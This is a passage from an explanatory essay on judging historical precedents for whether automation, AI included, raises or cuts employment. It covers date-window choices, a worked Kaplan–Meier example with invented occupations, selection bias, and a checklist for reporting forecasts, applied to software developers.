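The 75 percent is not the probability that a new machine will raise employment. Short and colleagues warn that appearing often in a multiverse doesn't make a result more likely to be true, because its frequency depends on which options the researcher listed. For example, adding 1950 as another end date for cotton and steel would raise the share to 25 of 32, or 78 percent, with no new cases.

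All four cells for telephone operators show a rise, but that consistency is misleading. Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial service cut the number of young operators by at least half in the cities that adopted it. Adding more dates can't correct this, because the grid only compares counts at two dates and doesn't show what they would have been without the technology. The grid also lacks a late end date for operators. AT&T did not finish replacing local operators until June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California, so a window that closes in 1940 leaves out almost two-thirds of the transition.

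### Cases that have not peaked yet

Some cases have no late end date because the machine is still new. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with *survival analysis*, which estimates how long an event takes to happen. For jobs, the event can be the peak in employment. An occupation that hasn't peaked by the end of the data is right-censored, which means we know only that any peak must come later.

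Suppose a historian wants to know how often employment in an occupation peaks within 20 years of a machine's arrival, and has followed ten occupations, all invented for this example. In four of them, employment peaked after 10, 20, 20 and 30 years. In the other six, it was still growing when observation stopped, after 5, 5, 15, 15, 25 and 40 years.

If the six unfinished cases are dropped, three of the remaining four had such a peak, or 75 percent. That figure is too high because it excludes every occupation that was still growing, including the one that had grown for 40 years. Counting the six as "no decline" gives three in ten, or 30 percent, which is too low because it treats an occupation followed for five years without a peak as if it had been followed for twenty.

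The usual solution, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps each unfinished case in the calculation for as long as somebody observed it.

| Years since the machine arrived | Still observed and not yet peaked | Peak in that year | Share that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 |

chance of no peak within 20 years = 7/8 × 3/5 = 52.5%

The estimated chance of a peak is 47.5 percent. The two occupations with five years of data drop out of the estimate before year 10, and the two with 15 years count at year 10 but not at year 20. A radiologist series that starts with Hinton's warning in 2016 would count only as ten years without a peak.

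The calculation assumes that unfinished cases will develop as older cases did at the same age, which is doubtful for AI. The cases with short records are mostly recent technologies, and if these spread faster than looms did, their peaks will come sooner than the estimate implies.

It is also hard to tell when employment has peaked. A historian in 1930 might have mistaken steel's 1920 level for its peak. Waiting 20 years before accepting a peak would have prevented that mistake. But teller employment was highest in 2007 in the survey of employers, so the same rule would leave it an unfinished case until 2027. A peak also does not show how far the number falls afterwards. Car workers and horses each count as one event, although car employment has recovered much of its loss and the horses' work has almost disappeared.

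### How the exercise goes wrong

A long list of results can look thorough and still be biased, most often because the author picked cases that are famous for how they ended. Horses are in the grid because engines replaced them, and tellers are there because they kept their jobs so long after cash machines arrived. A reader can spot this bias when the author can't state a rule that would produce the same list.

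Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, avoided this by starting from a census, which included occupations whose disappearance is rarely mentioned in arguments about automation. Boarding-house keepers declined because fewer people wanted their services, and telegraph operators declined because the telegraph became obsolete. Bessen counts neither as automation. An author asking whether AI could end an occupation by any means should count the telegraph operators, and would get a higher base rate than Bessen's one in 271.

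Cases from one country and period are less independent than they look, and one sign of this is that several change direction in the same years. American cotton mills and steelworks both employed fewer people in 1930 than in 1920. Automation might explain both declines, or both might reflect the slump that had begun by 1930. Foreign cases help to separate these explanations. Lebergott found that employment in cotton textiles doubled in the United States between 1880 and 1910 but grew by only about 20 percent in Britain. The American population was growing much faster, so the machines probably explain only part of the American rise.

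An author who wants to make a rival's conclusion look fragile can keep adding windows until some of them contradict it. Readers can spot this when the most extreme results come from windows that nobody would publish alone. The cotton windows that start in 1820 almost fit that description. Households still made some of the country's cloth then, so part of the mills' later growth was work moving out of the home. Without that start date, only one of the seven late cells shows a rise.

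Weighting every case equally can hide the most relevant ones. Suppose employment declined after 10 of 40 machines that did part of a job and after 3 of 4 machines that did all of it. The combined rate is 13 in 44, or 30 percent. It would still be 23 percent if none of the four had led to a decline, so the combined rate hardly depends on the cases that matter most if AI can do whole jobs. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

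### What to report

An author can cover all of this in a paragraph that gives:

1. the outcome, including whom the author counted and in which data
2. the start and end dates, the reason for each, and the other dates tried
3. the rule for including cases, how many there are, and which are unfinished
4. the counterfactual, or an admission that there isn't one
5. the spread of results and the choice that changes them most
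6. the observation that would change the author's mind

Take the claim "Automation has always created jobs, so AI will create jobs for programmers." A repaired version might read:

The United States will probably employ more software developers in May 2032 than in May 2022, the last spring before ChatGPT. Technology firms were hiring unusually fast in 2022, so the comparison will also use May 2019 as a start date, and 2030 and 2035 as end dates. The precedents are four groups of American workers who lost part of their work to machines: tellers, cotton workers, steelworkers and telephone operators. These are well-known cases, not a complete list. Each group was measured from two start dates. Employment was higher in all 16 comparisons with early or middle end dates, which came 10 to 140 years after the start, but in only two of the six with late end dates. There is no late count for the operators.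 Because the end date matters most, the forecast stops at 2035. It does not estimate how many developers there would have been without AI. The forecast is probably wrong if spending on developers' services grows more slowly than their pay for three years in a row.

The numbers come from the grid, but "probably" is a judgment, because four hand-picked cases aren't enough to calculate a probability. The weakest part of the forecast is the choice to compare developers with workers who lost only part of their work. If AI systems begin to build and maintain most software without developers, the horse will be a closer precedent than the steelworker, and the author should withdraw the forecast without waiting three years for the spending figures.
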